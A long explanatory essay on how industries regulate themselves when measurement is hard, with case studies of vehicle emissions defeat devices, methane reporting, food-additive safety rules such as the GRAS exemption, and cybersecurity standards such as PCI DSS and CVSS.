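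American regulators found an early example in 1993, when General Motors lent them a Cadillac for research. The official test did not include driving with the air conditioning on. With the climate control running, this type of Cadillac emitted up to 10 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, when the limit was 3.4. The company had programmed the engine to use more fuel in these conditions after customers complained of stalling. It argued that the rules were open to interpretation, but agreed in 1995 to recall 470,000 cars and pay an $11 million penalty.

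Three years later, seven makers of diesel truck engines settled similar charges. An EPA engineer, Leo Breton, had invented an instrument that could measure emissions from a moving vehicle. The agency used it on trucks in Virginia and found that their emission controls did not work as expected. The settlement included $83.4 million in penalties. Regulators later introduced on-road limits for heavy diesel engines, but they paid less attention to diesel cars, which made up under 1 percent of the American market.

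The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that had been studying diesel cars in several countries, hired West Virginia University to test three on American roads with portable instruments. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) identifies the cars only as A, B and C. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the two with high emissions were Volkswagens. They were a 2012 Jetta and a 2013 Passat, and the third car was a BMW X5.

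The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit over five routes, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed the official test cycle in California's laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. The starting conditions could not explain the gap, because the road tests began with warm engines, which usually pollute less than cold ones. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the limit, although it met the limit when cruising steadily on flat ground.

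The BMW met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on a hilly rural one. High emissions on the road are therefore a reason to investigate, but don't by themselves prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars.

California's regulators investigated further by repeating one phase of the official test cycle instead of following the standard sequence, and saw NOx emissions rise. Volkswagen had described the problem as a technical fault and begun recalling about 500,000 cars in December 2014, but the repair did not solve it. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. On 3 September 2015 the company admitted that its software recognised test conditions and switched to a cleaner setting. About 11 million cars worldwide were affected. The power to block sales seems to have mattered as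 much as the measurements, since Volkswagen had spent more than a year disputing what the data meant.

Later that month California announced new screening for defeat devices, including on-road measurements and special driving cycles. The EPA told manufacturers that it might test cars in any conditions reasonably expected in normal use. Europe had begun preparing on-road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, using European data that came mostly from members of the official group drafting those tests. The European Union made an on-road test compulsory for new types of car from September 2017, at first allowing them to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx.

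Legal disputes continued long after the measurements. In July 2026 the High Court in London largely sided with car makers in the first stage of a case over diesel emissions, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The trial examined 20 sample vehicles from five manufacturers, and the wider litigation involves about 1.6 million claimants. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* reports that the judge rejected most of the main allegations but found some faults. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that in November Mercedes argued it owed customers nothing because they had suffered no loss.

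### Methane, where the promise is to measure

Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes from wells, pipelines and tanks. A car maker can test a sample car on rollers in a laboratory, but a gas field has to be measured on site, where leaks may start and stop within hours.

For decades companies mostly calculated their methane emissions instead of measuring them. They counted their equipment and multiplied the number of each type by an emission factor, a standard estimate of how much one item leaks. If the factor for a valve is 2 kilograms a year, a company with 1,000 valves reports 2 tonnes, whether its valves are tight or leaking badly. The company can cut its reported emissions by removing valves but not by repairing them. The method also works badly when a few faults cause most of the pollution, because the sample used to set the factor can easily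 miss them.

Measurements from outside the equipment found much more methane than inventories had estimated. Alvarez and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain*, combined measurements at facilities and checked them against aircraft surveys. They estimated that the U.S. oil and gas industry emitted 13 million tonnes in 2015, about 60 percent more than the EPA's inventory. They suspected that the inventory missed releases during faults and other abnormal conditions. Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Methane Emissions from the Largest Oil-Producing Basin in the United States from Space*, used satellite data to estimate emissions from the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, and their figure was more than twice the inventory-based estimates.

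In *US Oil and Gas System Emissions from Nearly One Million Aerial Site Measurements*, Sherwin and colleagues (2024) used far more data and found that losses across six regions averaged about 3 percent of gas production, roughly three times the government's national estimate. The regions ranged from under 1 percent to almost 10 percent, so a single national factor would have been wrong for most of them. Fewer than 2 percent of well sites produced at least half of all well-site emissions. Aircraft miss small leaks and measure each site only briefly, so these totals also depend on statistical models, but the surveys all indicate that the inventories were too low.

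The Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0, a voluntary scheme that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) launched with partners in 2020, asks companies to replace calculations with measurements. Its members report at one of five levels:

1. One total for an asset or for all the company's operations in a country.
2. Separate totals for broad categories of emissions.
3. Figures for each detailed type of source, mostly from generic emission factors.
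4. Figures for each type of source, based on the company's own measurements or similarly specific methods.
5. Level 4 figures that the company has compared with independent measurements of whole sites.

At level 5, a company compares the total from its individual sources with a measurement of the whole site. Suppose the sources add up to 40 kilograms of methane an hour, but a drone flying around the site measures 100. The company then has to look for a missing source, a wrong emission factor or an error in the drone's estimate. The levels describe how a company obtained its figure, so a company at level 5 may emit more than one at level 1. A company that moves up may have to report an increase simply because it has started to measure properly.

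To earn the scheme's "Gold Standard", a company must have a credible plan to reach the top levels within three years for assets it operates and five years for assets it partly owns but doesn't operate. A company can make this promise before it knows its emissions, and outsiders can check whether it has kept to the timetable. The emissions figures are harder to check, and they still come from the companies, as they do in the Toxics Release Inventory. Members also set their own targets for reducing methane, which mean little if the starting figure is a poor estimate.

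When UNEP published *An Eye on Methane* in 2025, the partnership had about 150 members, which produced 42 percent of the world's oil and gas. About a third of global production was on course for emissions reporting based on real measurements. That is rapid growth for a voluntary scheme, but most production remained outside it, and companies with poor records have an obvious reason not to join. UNEP also uses satellites to alert governments and companies to very large leaks. The share of alerts that received a response rose in a year from 1 percent to only 12 percent.

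## How did food additives come to be judged safe, and who does the judging?

In 1900, American firms preserved meat with borax, milk with formaldehyde and ketchup with sodium benzoate. Chemists could detect and weigh these substances, but they had no agreed way to find out how much a person could safely eat.

Harvey Wiley, chief chemist of the US Department of Agriculture, tried to find out by experiment whether food preservatives were safe. In 1902, with $5,000 from Congress, he recruited twelve healthy young men and fed them in the basement of his laboratory. Newspapers called them the "Poison Squad". Each man ate ordinary meals, then meals with a preservative, then ordinary meals again, so Wiley could compare the man's condition across the three periods. Staff weighed the food, took the men's temperature and pulse, and analysed their urine and faeces. The first preservative tested was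 borax, which the cooks hid in butter until the men began to avoid the butter. Wiley eventually gave it to them in capsules.

Wiley reported in 1904 that large doses of borax caused headaches, stomach trouble and loss of appetite. He judged even half a gram a day too much to eat regularly. The trials could show that a large dose made some healthy men ill within weeks, but very little about small doses, slow diseases such as cancer, or the effects on children and the sick. No second group ate the same meals without the preservative, so a cold that spread among the men could have been mistaken for an effect of borax. Once the borax was given in capsules instead of butter, the men also knew what they were taking, and people often feel ill when they expect to.

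The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned added ingredients that might make food harmful, but it didn't specify amounts. Wiley wanted benzoate out of food altogether. Many ketchup makers said they couldn't do without it, although Heinz had learned to make ketchup without it and advertised this. After manufacturers complained, President Theodore Roosevelt appointed a board of scientists in 1908 under the chemist Ira Remsen. The board had to judge both benzoate and saccharin, a sweetener discovered in Remsen's own laboratory. Teams at three universities fed benzoate to young men, and in 1909 the board reported that small doses of it were harmless. The government sided with the board, and Wiley resigned in 1912.

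Both sides had fed benzoate to healthy young men, but neither had a rule for deciding whether an additive that left those men well was safe for everyone. The lack of a rule favoured the manufacturers, because the Supreme Court held in 1914 that the government had to show that an added substance might injure health in the amount present. Wiley may have been too strict about benzoate, which US regulations now allow at up to 0.1 percent of a food.

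### The hundredfold safety factor

By the 1950s toxicologists had replaced the young men with rats and dogs. In a typical study, they give groups of animals different daily doses, often for most of the animals' lives, and compare them with a group that gets none. The highest dose at which they see no harm is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), set out the case for dividing this dose by 100 to get a limit for people. A joint committee of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted the same approach in 1961. It called the result the acceptable daily intake, meaning the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk:

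acceptable daily intake = NOAEL ÷ safety factor.

Suppose rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 100 gives a daily limit of 0.5 mg/kg, which is 30 mg for a 60 kg adult and 10 mg for a 20 kg child. If a soft drink contains 20 mg of the additive per litre, the adult reaches the limit after a litre and a half and the child after half a litre. A regulator therefore also has to know what people eat and drink.

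The 50 in this calculation comes from measurement, but it depends on the study's design. If researchers tested doses of 10, 50 and 250 mg/kg and saw harm only at 250, harm might begin at 60 or at 240. The number of animals matters too. If none of 50 animals falls ill, the true rate of illness at that dose could still be almost 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With ten animals, it could be 26 percent. A small study is therefore more likely to miss harm and lead to a lenient limit, which rewards a company for testing badly. Many toxicologists now prefer to fit a curve to the results from all the dose groups, because a small study then tends to produce more uncertainty and a stricter limit.

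The factor of 100 is a convention. Lehman and Fitzhugh argued that people might be more sensitive than laboratory animals and that some people are more sensitive than others, but they presented 100 as a good target, not as a number they had derived. Toxicologists later explained it as a factor of ten for the difference between animals and people, times ten for the differences among people. If both differences really are tenfold for some substance, the most sensitive people have no margin left, because 50 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 is 0.5, which is the limit itself. If people are no more sensitive than rats, the limit is much stricter than it needs to be.

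The safety factor allows for what is unknown without measuring it, as safety margins generally do. Better evidence can replace part of the factor. WHO could base its carbon monoxide limits on tests of people with heart disease, so it did not have to guess how rats differ from people. Most new additives have no such tests. Still, a company and an inspector who accept the convention can work out the same limit from the same study, which was impossible in Wiley's time.

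### The Delaney clause

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 reversed the burden of proof. A company now had to convince the FDA that a new additive was safe before using it. The FDA's regulations define safety as "a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that the intended use is not harmful. The regulations require those scientists to consider how much of the additive people will probably eat, the combined effect of related substances in the diet, and a margin of safety.

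Congress allowed no such judgement for substances that cause cancer. The Delaney clause, named after the New York congressman James Delaney, forbids the FDA to approve any additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Safety factors are based on the assumption that harm begins only above some threshold dose. Many scientists in the 1950s doubted that carcinogens had one, since a single damaged cell might grow into a tumour. A ban avoided the question of dose and meant that companies could lobby only over whether a substance caused cancer at all.

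But for traces that nobody added deliberately, such as chemicals that seep out of packaging, "none" meant none that a chemist could find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrapper leaves 2 parts per billion of a carcinogen in food. A laboratory that can detect one part per million finds nothing, and the wrapper is legal. Twenty years later, a laboratory that can detect one part per billion finds the carcinogen, and the wrapper is illegal. The rule has become stricter, but the harm, if there is any, hasn't changed, because someone who eats half a kilogram of the food a day still swallows a millionth of a gram of the carcinogen.

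Something similar happened with diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers used to fatten cattle. In 1962 Congress allowed carcinogenic drugs in livestock as long as an approved test found no residue in the meat. In the early 1970s more sensitive methods found DES in beef liver, and the FDA eventually banned its use in livestock. The agency also wanted a definition of "no residue" that would not change with every new instrument, and in 1987 it defined the term as an amount that would raise a person's lifetime risk of cancer by no more than one in a million. That replaced a limit of detection with an estimate of harm, although the estimate depends on extrapolating from high doses in animals to tiny doses in people.

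The FDA could not apply this reasoning everywhere. It tried to allow two cosmetic dyes because it estimated the lifetime cancer risk at one in 19 billion for one and no more than one in nine million for the other. But in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the Delaney clause for colourings, which Congress added in 1960, had no exception for trivial risks. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996 but left it in place for additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the food colouring Red No. 3 because high doses caused tumours in male rats, though it said the mechanism behind those tumours does not occur in people. Food makers have until January 2027 to stop using it.

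### The exemption for substances "generally recognized as safe"

The same 1958 law that banned carcinogens at any dose exempted a much larger group of substances from approval. *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?* recounts that legislators did not want to make the FDA approve salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar. The law's definition of "food additive" therefore excludes any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for its intended use. The experts can rely on scientific evidence or, for substances in common use before 1958, on experience.

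Long use in food turned out to be weak evidence that an additive was safe. In 1969 the FDA banned cyclamate, an artificial sweetener it had considered generally recognized as safe (GRAS), after new studies raised doubts about its safety. It then hired an independent scientific body to re-examine the other GRAS substances. *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that a committee reviewed 422 substances between about 1972 and 1982 and questioned 35. For 30 of them, the committee lacked sufficient evidence of safety. One was carnauba wax, which food makers had used since 1900, but the committee could find no published information about its safety. For the other five, including salt, the evidence did not show that current consumption was harmless. Long use can reveal that a substance makes people ill within hours, but it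 is unlikely to reveal that a substance slightly raises the rate of heart disease. By the end of 2009 the FDA had confirmed 17 of the 35 as GRAS and had neither confirmed nor revoked the status of the other 18.

The exemption also did not say who decides whether experts agree. From 1972 a company could ask the FDA to confirm its view, but each request led to a full public rule-making. In 1997 the FDA proposed a quicker system and began to use it at once. A company may now send the agency a notice with its evidence, or decide for itself without telling anyone. If it sends a notice, the FDA replies that it has no questions, that the notice does not give enough basis for the claim, or that it has stopped its review at the company's request.

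This last option is odd because the law requires common knowledge among experts that a substance is safe, and experts outside the company can hardly agree on the safety of a use they have never heard of.

The flavour industry has a more open arrangement. Since 1960 its trade association, the Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association, has run a panel that judges the safety of flavourings for member companies. In 2010 the association had about 70 member companies, and the panel had eight academic members, who filled in financial disclosure forms and did not know which company had submitted a substance. Companies were not supposed to sell a flavouring until the panel had accepted it. By June 2009 the panel had accepted 2,648 substances, and the association had told the FDA about all of them. The FDA does not review these decisions. GAO considered the scheme about as transparent as the FDA's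 notices, but critics point out that the panel's published lists leave out its reasoning and safety data.

Even a careful panel assesses only the question it is given. Diacetyl, which gives microwave popcorn a buttery taste, has a GRAS status that concerns eating it, but in 2006 campaigners petitioned the FDA to revoke that status because of lung disease in people who had inhaled it.

### Companies that judge their own ingredients

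GAO counted 274 notices from companies between 1998 and 2008. The FDA had no questions about 211 of them, found 16 insufficient and stopped reviewing 41 at the company's request. The other six were pending. So about a fifth of the claims that companies chose to submit to the FDA did not succeed, at least at the first attempt. A company whose notice was found insufficient did not have to stop selling the substance.

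Nobody knows how the safety claims that companies kept to themselves would have fared under FDA review. FDA officials could not estimate how many there were. One international food company told GAO that it made about five such judgements a year without notifying the FDA, usually for new uses of accepted substances. The FDA announced random audits of companies' evidence in 1997 but had carried out none by 2010. Researchers could assess the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme because every large plant had to report its chemical releases. No equivalent database covers food ingredients, and GAO noted that doctors and officials would struggle to trace an illness to one ingredient among many.

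Two studies looked at who makes the judgements. Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, examined all 451 notices that companies had sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer, an employee of its consultants, or a panel that one of them had selected made every judgement. The panels had 3.5 members on average, and one person sat on 128 of the 290. At least one of the ten busiest panellists sat on 225 of them. Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023), in *Out of balance*, repeated the exercise for 403 later notices and found much the same:

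| | 1997–2012 | 2015–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the manufacturer's employee | 22% | 30% |
| Judged by a consulting firm's employee | 13% | 13% |
| Judged by a panel that the manufacturer or a consultant chose | 64% | 57% |
| Busiest panellists | 10 people held 43% of seats | 7 people held 46% of seats |

In 2017 the FDA published draft advice on choosing panels, which recommended, among other things, that organisers should not sit on their own panels. Matouskova and colleagues found no panel from the next three years that followed the advice. A managing partner of one consulting firm frequently sat on the firm's own panels.

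These studies document conflicts of interest but do not show that any particular judgement was wrong, as Neltner and colleagues acknowledge. Several of the researchers worked for groups that campaign on food chemicals, though their counts come from public records. Matouskova and colleagues suspect that companies rehire panellists who agree with them. That is plausible, but companies might also rehire people who know the FDA's requirements well. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to give the same evidence to independent experts and compare their verdicts with the panels'.

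The system has a reasonable defence. Companies remain legally responsible for the safety of their food, and harming customers is bad for business. FDA officials told GAO that they were not very worried about missing some GRAS substances, because these generally pose little risk. The agency also lacks the staff to review everything, and between 2005 and 2008 it met its own 180-day target for only 44 percent of completed notices. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to notify the FDA, because food companies often prefer ingredients it has reviewed. Industry officials also maintain that their internal reviews are as rigorous as the agency's (Perrone, 2026, *FDA’s new additive list isn’t a ban — and won’t be checked*).

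The last claim is hard to test while the reviews are private, and one episode is evidence against it. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young drinkers, the FDA asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had judged this use of caffeine to be GRAS. According to Neltner and colleagues, none of them had. When companies judge their own ingredients, outsiders don't learn which companies have skipped the judgement until somebody asks.

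A more recent case involved tara flour, a plant protein that had entered the food supply without FDA review. In 2022, hundreds of people fell ill after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained it. Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* lists the flour among the examples the FDA now uses to justify changing the rules. The flour would probably have reached the market under a notice system too, but the FDA would have known where to look.

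### The plan to end unreported judgements

In August 2026 the FDA proposed to make notices compulsory, as the law firm Covington summarises in *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026). A company would have to notify the FDA before selling a substance it had judged to be GRAS, unless an exception applied. For substances already on sale, it could send a short form with the name, uses and amounts, without explaining why it considered them safe. The flavour panel's decisions would be exempt only if the FDA had formally reviewed the substance.

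The change would give the FDA a list of what is in food, but not an independent judgement of whether those ingredients are safe. Companies could start selling before the agency had finished its review, because the FDA accepts that it has no power to require approval for GRAS substances. It also does not claim that a missing notice would by itself make a food illegal, but would treat the omission as one reason to look at the substance sooner. Susan Mayne, a former head of the FDA's food programme, told Perrone that the agency would still not review most of these ingredients for safety. The consumer group CSPI (2026) called the proposal an important step but criticised its lack of clear enforcement.

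Even so, a list would help both outside scientists and the FDA. Scientists cannot question the safety of a substance they don't know is in use, and the FDA cannot add up people's total intake of related chemicals, as its own definition of safety requires, without knowing which foods contain them.

As of early December 2026, the rule was still a proposal, open for public comment until 9 December. FDA officials repeated at an October webinar that it would preserve the legal exemption (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). If the FDA adopts the rule unchanged, companies will have about 14 months from publication to declare existing substances and about 20 months before notices for new ones become compulsory. A court challenge may delay this, and *Self-GRAS No More?*, an analysis by another law firm, AGG, predicts a serious one.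 Compulsory review before sale would need an act of Congress.

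## How does cybersecurity regulate itself without a measure of security?

Computer attackers adapt to defenses, whereas a food additive has the same effect on the body whichever test a toxicologist chooses. Attackers look for whatever the defenders forgot to check and try another way in when one closes, so a system that resisted every attack last year may fall to a new one this year.

Attacks are also hard to count. Many companies keep a break-in quiet if they can, and some never notice it. When a company reports no break-ins, its defences may be strong, or nobody may have tried very hard to get in.

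Security researchers have tried to find a unit for security. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 computing conference, describes work at Chalmers University in Sweden based on the idea that a more secure system takes more effort to break into. The researchers had no data on real attackers, so they asked students to break into a system. The times to a breach seemed to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours, which implies that about 14 percent of attempts would take longer than eight. This measure has a unit, and other people could repeat the experiment. But the four-hour mean applies to those students and that system, and a criminal who already knows of a flaw may need only minutes.

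### Herley's argument

Because there is no measure of security, most security rules list precautions instead of setting a required level of security. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that precautions can be added to such lists but there is no good way to remove them.

If a precaution such as long passwords is sufficient for security, no system that uses it will ever suffer a break-in, so a single break-in at a system with long passwords refutes the claim. If the precaution is necessary, every system that will never suffer a break-in must use it. To refute that claim, someone would have to find a system with short passwords that will never suffer a break-in, and nobody can observe that a break-in will never happen. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but a believer in long passwords can always answer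 that the break-in has not happened yet.

As a result, a new attack can justify adding a precaution, but no observation can justify removing one. The combined burden can become absurd. Someone who follows the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts has to memorize the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

Herley argues that even the weaker claim that a listed precaution improves security is hard to refute, because people rarely accept a finding of no difference as proof that the precaution is useless. They often have good reasons. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks. Attackers may also be using an easier route for now, or the attack may be too rare to study. Suppose an attack hits one user in a million each year and the precaution halves the risk. A researcher would need to follow about 47 million users with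 the precaution and 47 million without it for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue, more hopefully, that security claims can improve through counterexamples, because each successful attack shows researchers where a claim was wrong. That is a fair account of how defences get stronger, but Herley already accepts that an attack can refute a claim that precautions are sufficient. Such counterexamples still don't identify precautions that people could drop.

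Herley's argument also applies only to predictions without a time limit. An insurer that predicts at most five claims next year from 1,000 certified firms can turn out to be wrong. Herley recommends stating in advance the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. A voluntary scheme could state those conditions and make predictions with a time limit, if it could get honest figures on break-ins.

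### Grading how a product was examined

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for rating computer systems, which people called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The ratings ran from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system had to identify each user and record what that user did. A B-class system also had to enforce labels such as "secret", whatever its users wanted. An A1 system did much the same as a B3 system, but its makers had to verify the design with formal mathematical methods.

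Government staff examined the products, and government purchasing gave companies a reason to take part. Under a 1987 policy, federal agencies had to have C2 protection within five years on shared systems that held sensitive information. But an examination could take years and covered only one version of a product in a particular set-up. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 earned its C2 rating in 1995 for use on a computer with no network connection.

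The United States, Canada and four European countries then developed a joint replacement, the Common Criteria, which first appeared in 1996. It separates what a product is supposed to do from how thoroughly someone has checked it. The manufacturer lists the product's security claims, often following a template for that type of product. A private laboratory, which the manufacturer pays and a national agency supervises, then examines the product at one of seven levels. At level 1 it mainly tests whether the functions work as described. At level 4 it also studies the design and some of the source code, and level 7 requires formal proofs about the design. Again, the main penalty for failing is losing government customers.

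A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, which does not necessarily make the product more secure. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002. The template behind it assumed well-managed, non-hostile users who might at most make casual attempts to get around the controls. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate was accurate under the template's assumptions, but few owners of internet-connected computers could assume that no one else online was hostile.

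### The payment card standard

Stolen card numbers cost the card industry money, so Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks had a commercial reason to regulate security themselves. In December 2004 they combined their separate rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. It has twelve main requirements and more than 200 detailed ones. The main requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and restricting who can see them. Most of the standard's requirements are means-based rules, which prescribe the measures a company must take.

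The card networks enforce the standard through contracts. They can fine the bank that handles a shop's card payments, and the bank's contract lets it pass the fine on to the shop. They can also stop a company from handling cards, which would force many to close. Large companies must hire a private assessor trained and approved by the industry's standards council, while most small shops assess themselves with a questionnaire. The penalty is large, as it was for nuclear utilities, but a large company chooses and pays the assessor who decides whether it passes. Nevada has since passed a law requiring businesses that accept cards to comply with the standard.

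Heartland Payment Systems, an American company that processed card payments for shops, passed its assessment in April 2008. Intruders had entered its corporate network months earlier through a flaw in a web page, and soon after the assessment they reached the system that handled payments. Prosecutors later put the theft at more than 130 million card numbers. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in March 2009, two months after the company disclosed the breach. Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards. The supermarket chain Hannaford also received its certificate while thieves were inside its network.

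A Visa executive responded in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found to be compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, since assessors check only a sample of systems and a company can lapse the day after it passes. But investigators search for lapses unusually carefully after a breach. If nine in ten companies have some lapse on a list of more than 200 requirements, investigators will find one at about nine in ten breached companies, even if the lapses had nothing to do with the breaches. To test Visa's claim, someone would have to search just as carefully at companies that had not been breached. Without that comparison, Visa's defence makes the claim that compliance is enough to prevent a breach almost as hard to refute as the claims Herley criticises, that particular measures are necessary for security.

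### A framework without a pass mark

The Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids this problem because it doesn't certify anyone. NIST published it in 2014, after a presidential order asked for voluntary guidance for companies that run power grids, hospitals and other critical services. It sorts security work into six broad functions: identify, protect, detect, respond, recover and, since 2024, govern. A company describes its current practices and the ones it wants, then plans how to close the gap. This is a management-based rule that a company applies to itself, and it can suit a bank and a waterworks equally well. But two companies can both truthfully say they use the framework even if one is far easier to break into. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, cites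 earlier interviews in which firms often simply adopted such a framework. The frameworks guide spending but do not evaluate whether it makes a breach less likely.

NIST cannot punish a company for using the framework badly. Federal agencies have had to use it since 2017, and customers or insurers may ask about it. A company that misrepresents its security can also face a fraud case, at least in principle. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds for overstating its security practices to investors. SolarWinds had said on its website that it followed the framework. The Hacker News reports that in November 2025 the SEC asked the court to dismiss the case, though the agency said this did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases.

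### What severity scores measure

The number that security staff see most often is the score of a software flaw in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable part of the system, an analyst adds two components:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U.

C, I and A reflect how far an attacker could read data, change it or make it unavailable, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four reflect how close the attacker must get, how complex the attack is, what access rights it needs and whether a user has to do something, such as click a link. The analyst caps the total at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. For a flaw that gives an attacker full control, this produces:

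| What the attacker needs | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an internet connection | 3.9 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| An internet connection and a user who clicks | 2.8 | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Access to the machine itself, but no special rights | 2.5 | 5.9 | 8.4 |

The weights came from expert judgement, so a flaw that scores 8 is not twice as dangerous as one that scores 4. The basic score also leaves out whether anybody is using the flaw and how important the affected computer is. Optional parts of the system cover some of this, but many organisations use only the basic score. Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a large share of the world's secure websites, scored only 5.0 under the version then in use. The score was low because the flaw leaked data but did not let attackers change anything or shut the server down.

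These omissions matter when a rule depends on the score. Under the payment card standard, a company usually fails its quarterly scan if an internet-facing system has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of research on which precautions work, reports that only about 5 percent of known flaws are ever used by attackers. A company that patches strictly by score may therefore spend much of its effort on flaws that nobody will use. A US government catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used is a better guide to what to patch first, but it can't include a flaw until someone has used it.

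### Do the precautions reduce break-ins?

*SoK* (Woods and Böhme, 2021), a review of attempts to quantify cyber risk, explains why simple comparisons between firms can mislead. In some data, firms that spend more on security or install more updates suffer more break-ins. This can happen because firms that attract criminals, such as banks, buy better defences, and because many firms buy theirs just after an attack. When researchers account for how exposed a firm is and how attractive it is to criminals, indicators of good security help to explain which firms get hacked. Even so, Woods and Böhme concluded that the answer to which precautions reduce harm was "unavailable based on current evidence".

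Gandal and colleagues had unusually good data from an official survey that Israeli firms were legally required to answer. They studied 993 firms that knew of a 2017 government security directive. In the raw data, firms with more precautions reported more incidents. To remove the effect of firms buying defences after an attack, the researchers used full implementation of the directive to predict how many precautions a firm had. Firms that had fully implemented it took 15.8 of 20 precautions on average, and 42 percent had to deal with an attack in the past year. The other firms took 14.7 on average, and 49 percent had to deal with an attack. Put simply, the researchers attributed the whole gap of 7 percentage points to about one extra precaution.

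After adjusting for size, industry and other differences, Gandal and colleagues estimated that six basic precautions cut the chance of an incident at the most exposed firms from 80 to 42 percent. It is believable that the precautions help, but the size of the effect is less certain. A firm that fully implements a directive of more than 140 pages is probably also careful in ways the survey did not measure, and the estimate includes the effect of that care. The survey also counted failed attacks as incidents.

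*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* brought together 18 studies, eleven of them from industry. Reducing the number of ways into a network and installing patches quickly most consistently performed best. The results for multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone, seem to conflict. In Microsoft's data it cut the risk of account takeover by 99 percent, but among eleven precautions that the insurance broker Marsh compared across whole organisations, it had the weakest association with fewer insurance claims. One explanation is that companies leave gaps when they introduce it, and an attacker needs only one. If so, certifying that a company has the precaution misses most of what matters, because it doesn't check for those gaps. Few of the 18 studies could separate cause from correlation, and none was a randomised trial.

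The same difficulty affects the evidence for Cyber Essentials, a voluntary British scheme that the government launched in 2014. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection against malicious software, and updates. For the basic certificate, a company answers questions about itself and an assessor checks the answers. For the "Plus" version, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems. More than 340 private firms issue the certificates, which last a year. Pressure to join comes mainly from customers, because some government contracts require a certificate.

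An early study found that the scheme's controls at least partly dealt with 98.5 percent of relevant flaws. The researchers picked 200 flaws at random and applied them to four imaginary companies, assuming the companies installed patches on time. In practice, companies often install patches late, and attackers do not choose flaws at random.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, surveyed 606 organisations with current or past certificates and 516 that had never had one. Of the first group, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them from common attacks. The evaluation did not try to measure the scheme's effect on the number of successful attacks, because such attacks may be rare and organisations may be reluctant to admit them. Among organisations that used the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8 percent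 said they had noticed fewer incidents, 35 percent said they had not and 57 percent could not tell.

The most striking evidence comes from insurance. According to a figure cited by Pye Tait Consulting, certified organisations made 80 percent fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. By the scheme's tenth anniversary in 2024, the figure was 92 percent, and a UK minister said in a government speech that the government could now "prove" that the scheme helped. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps run the scheme, says the figure came from the provider of the free insurance that comes with a certificate.

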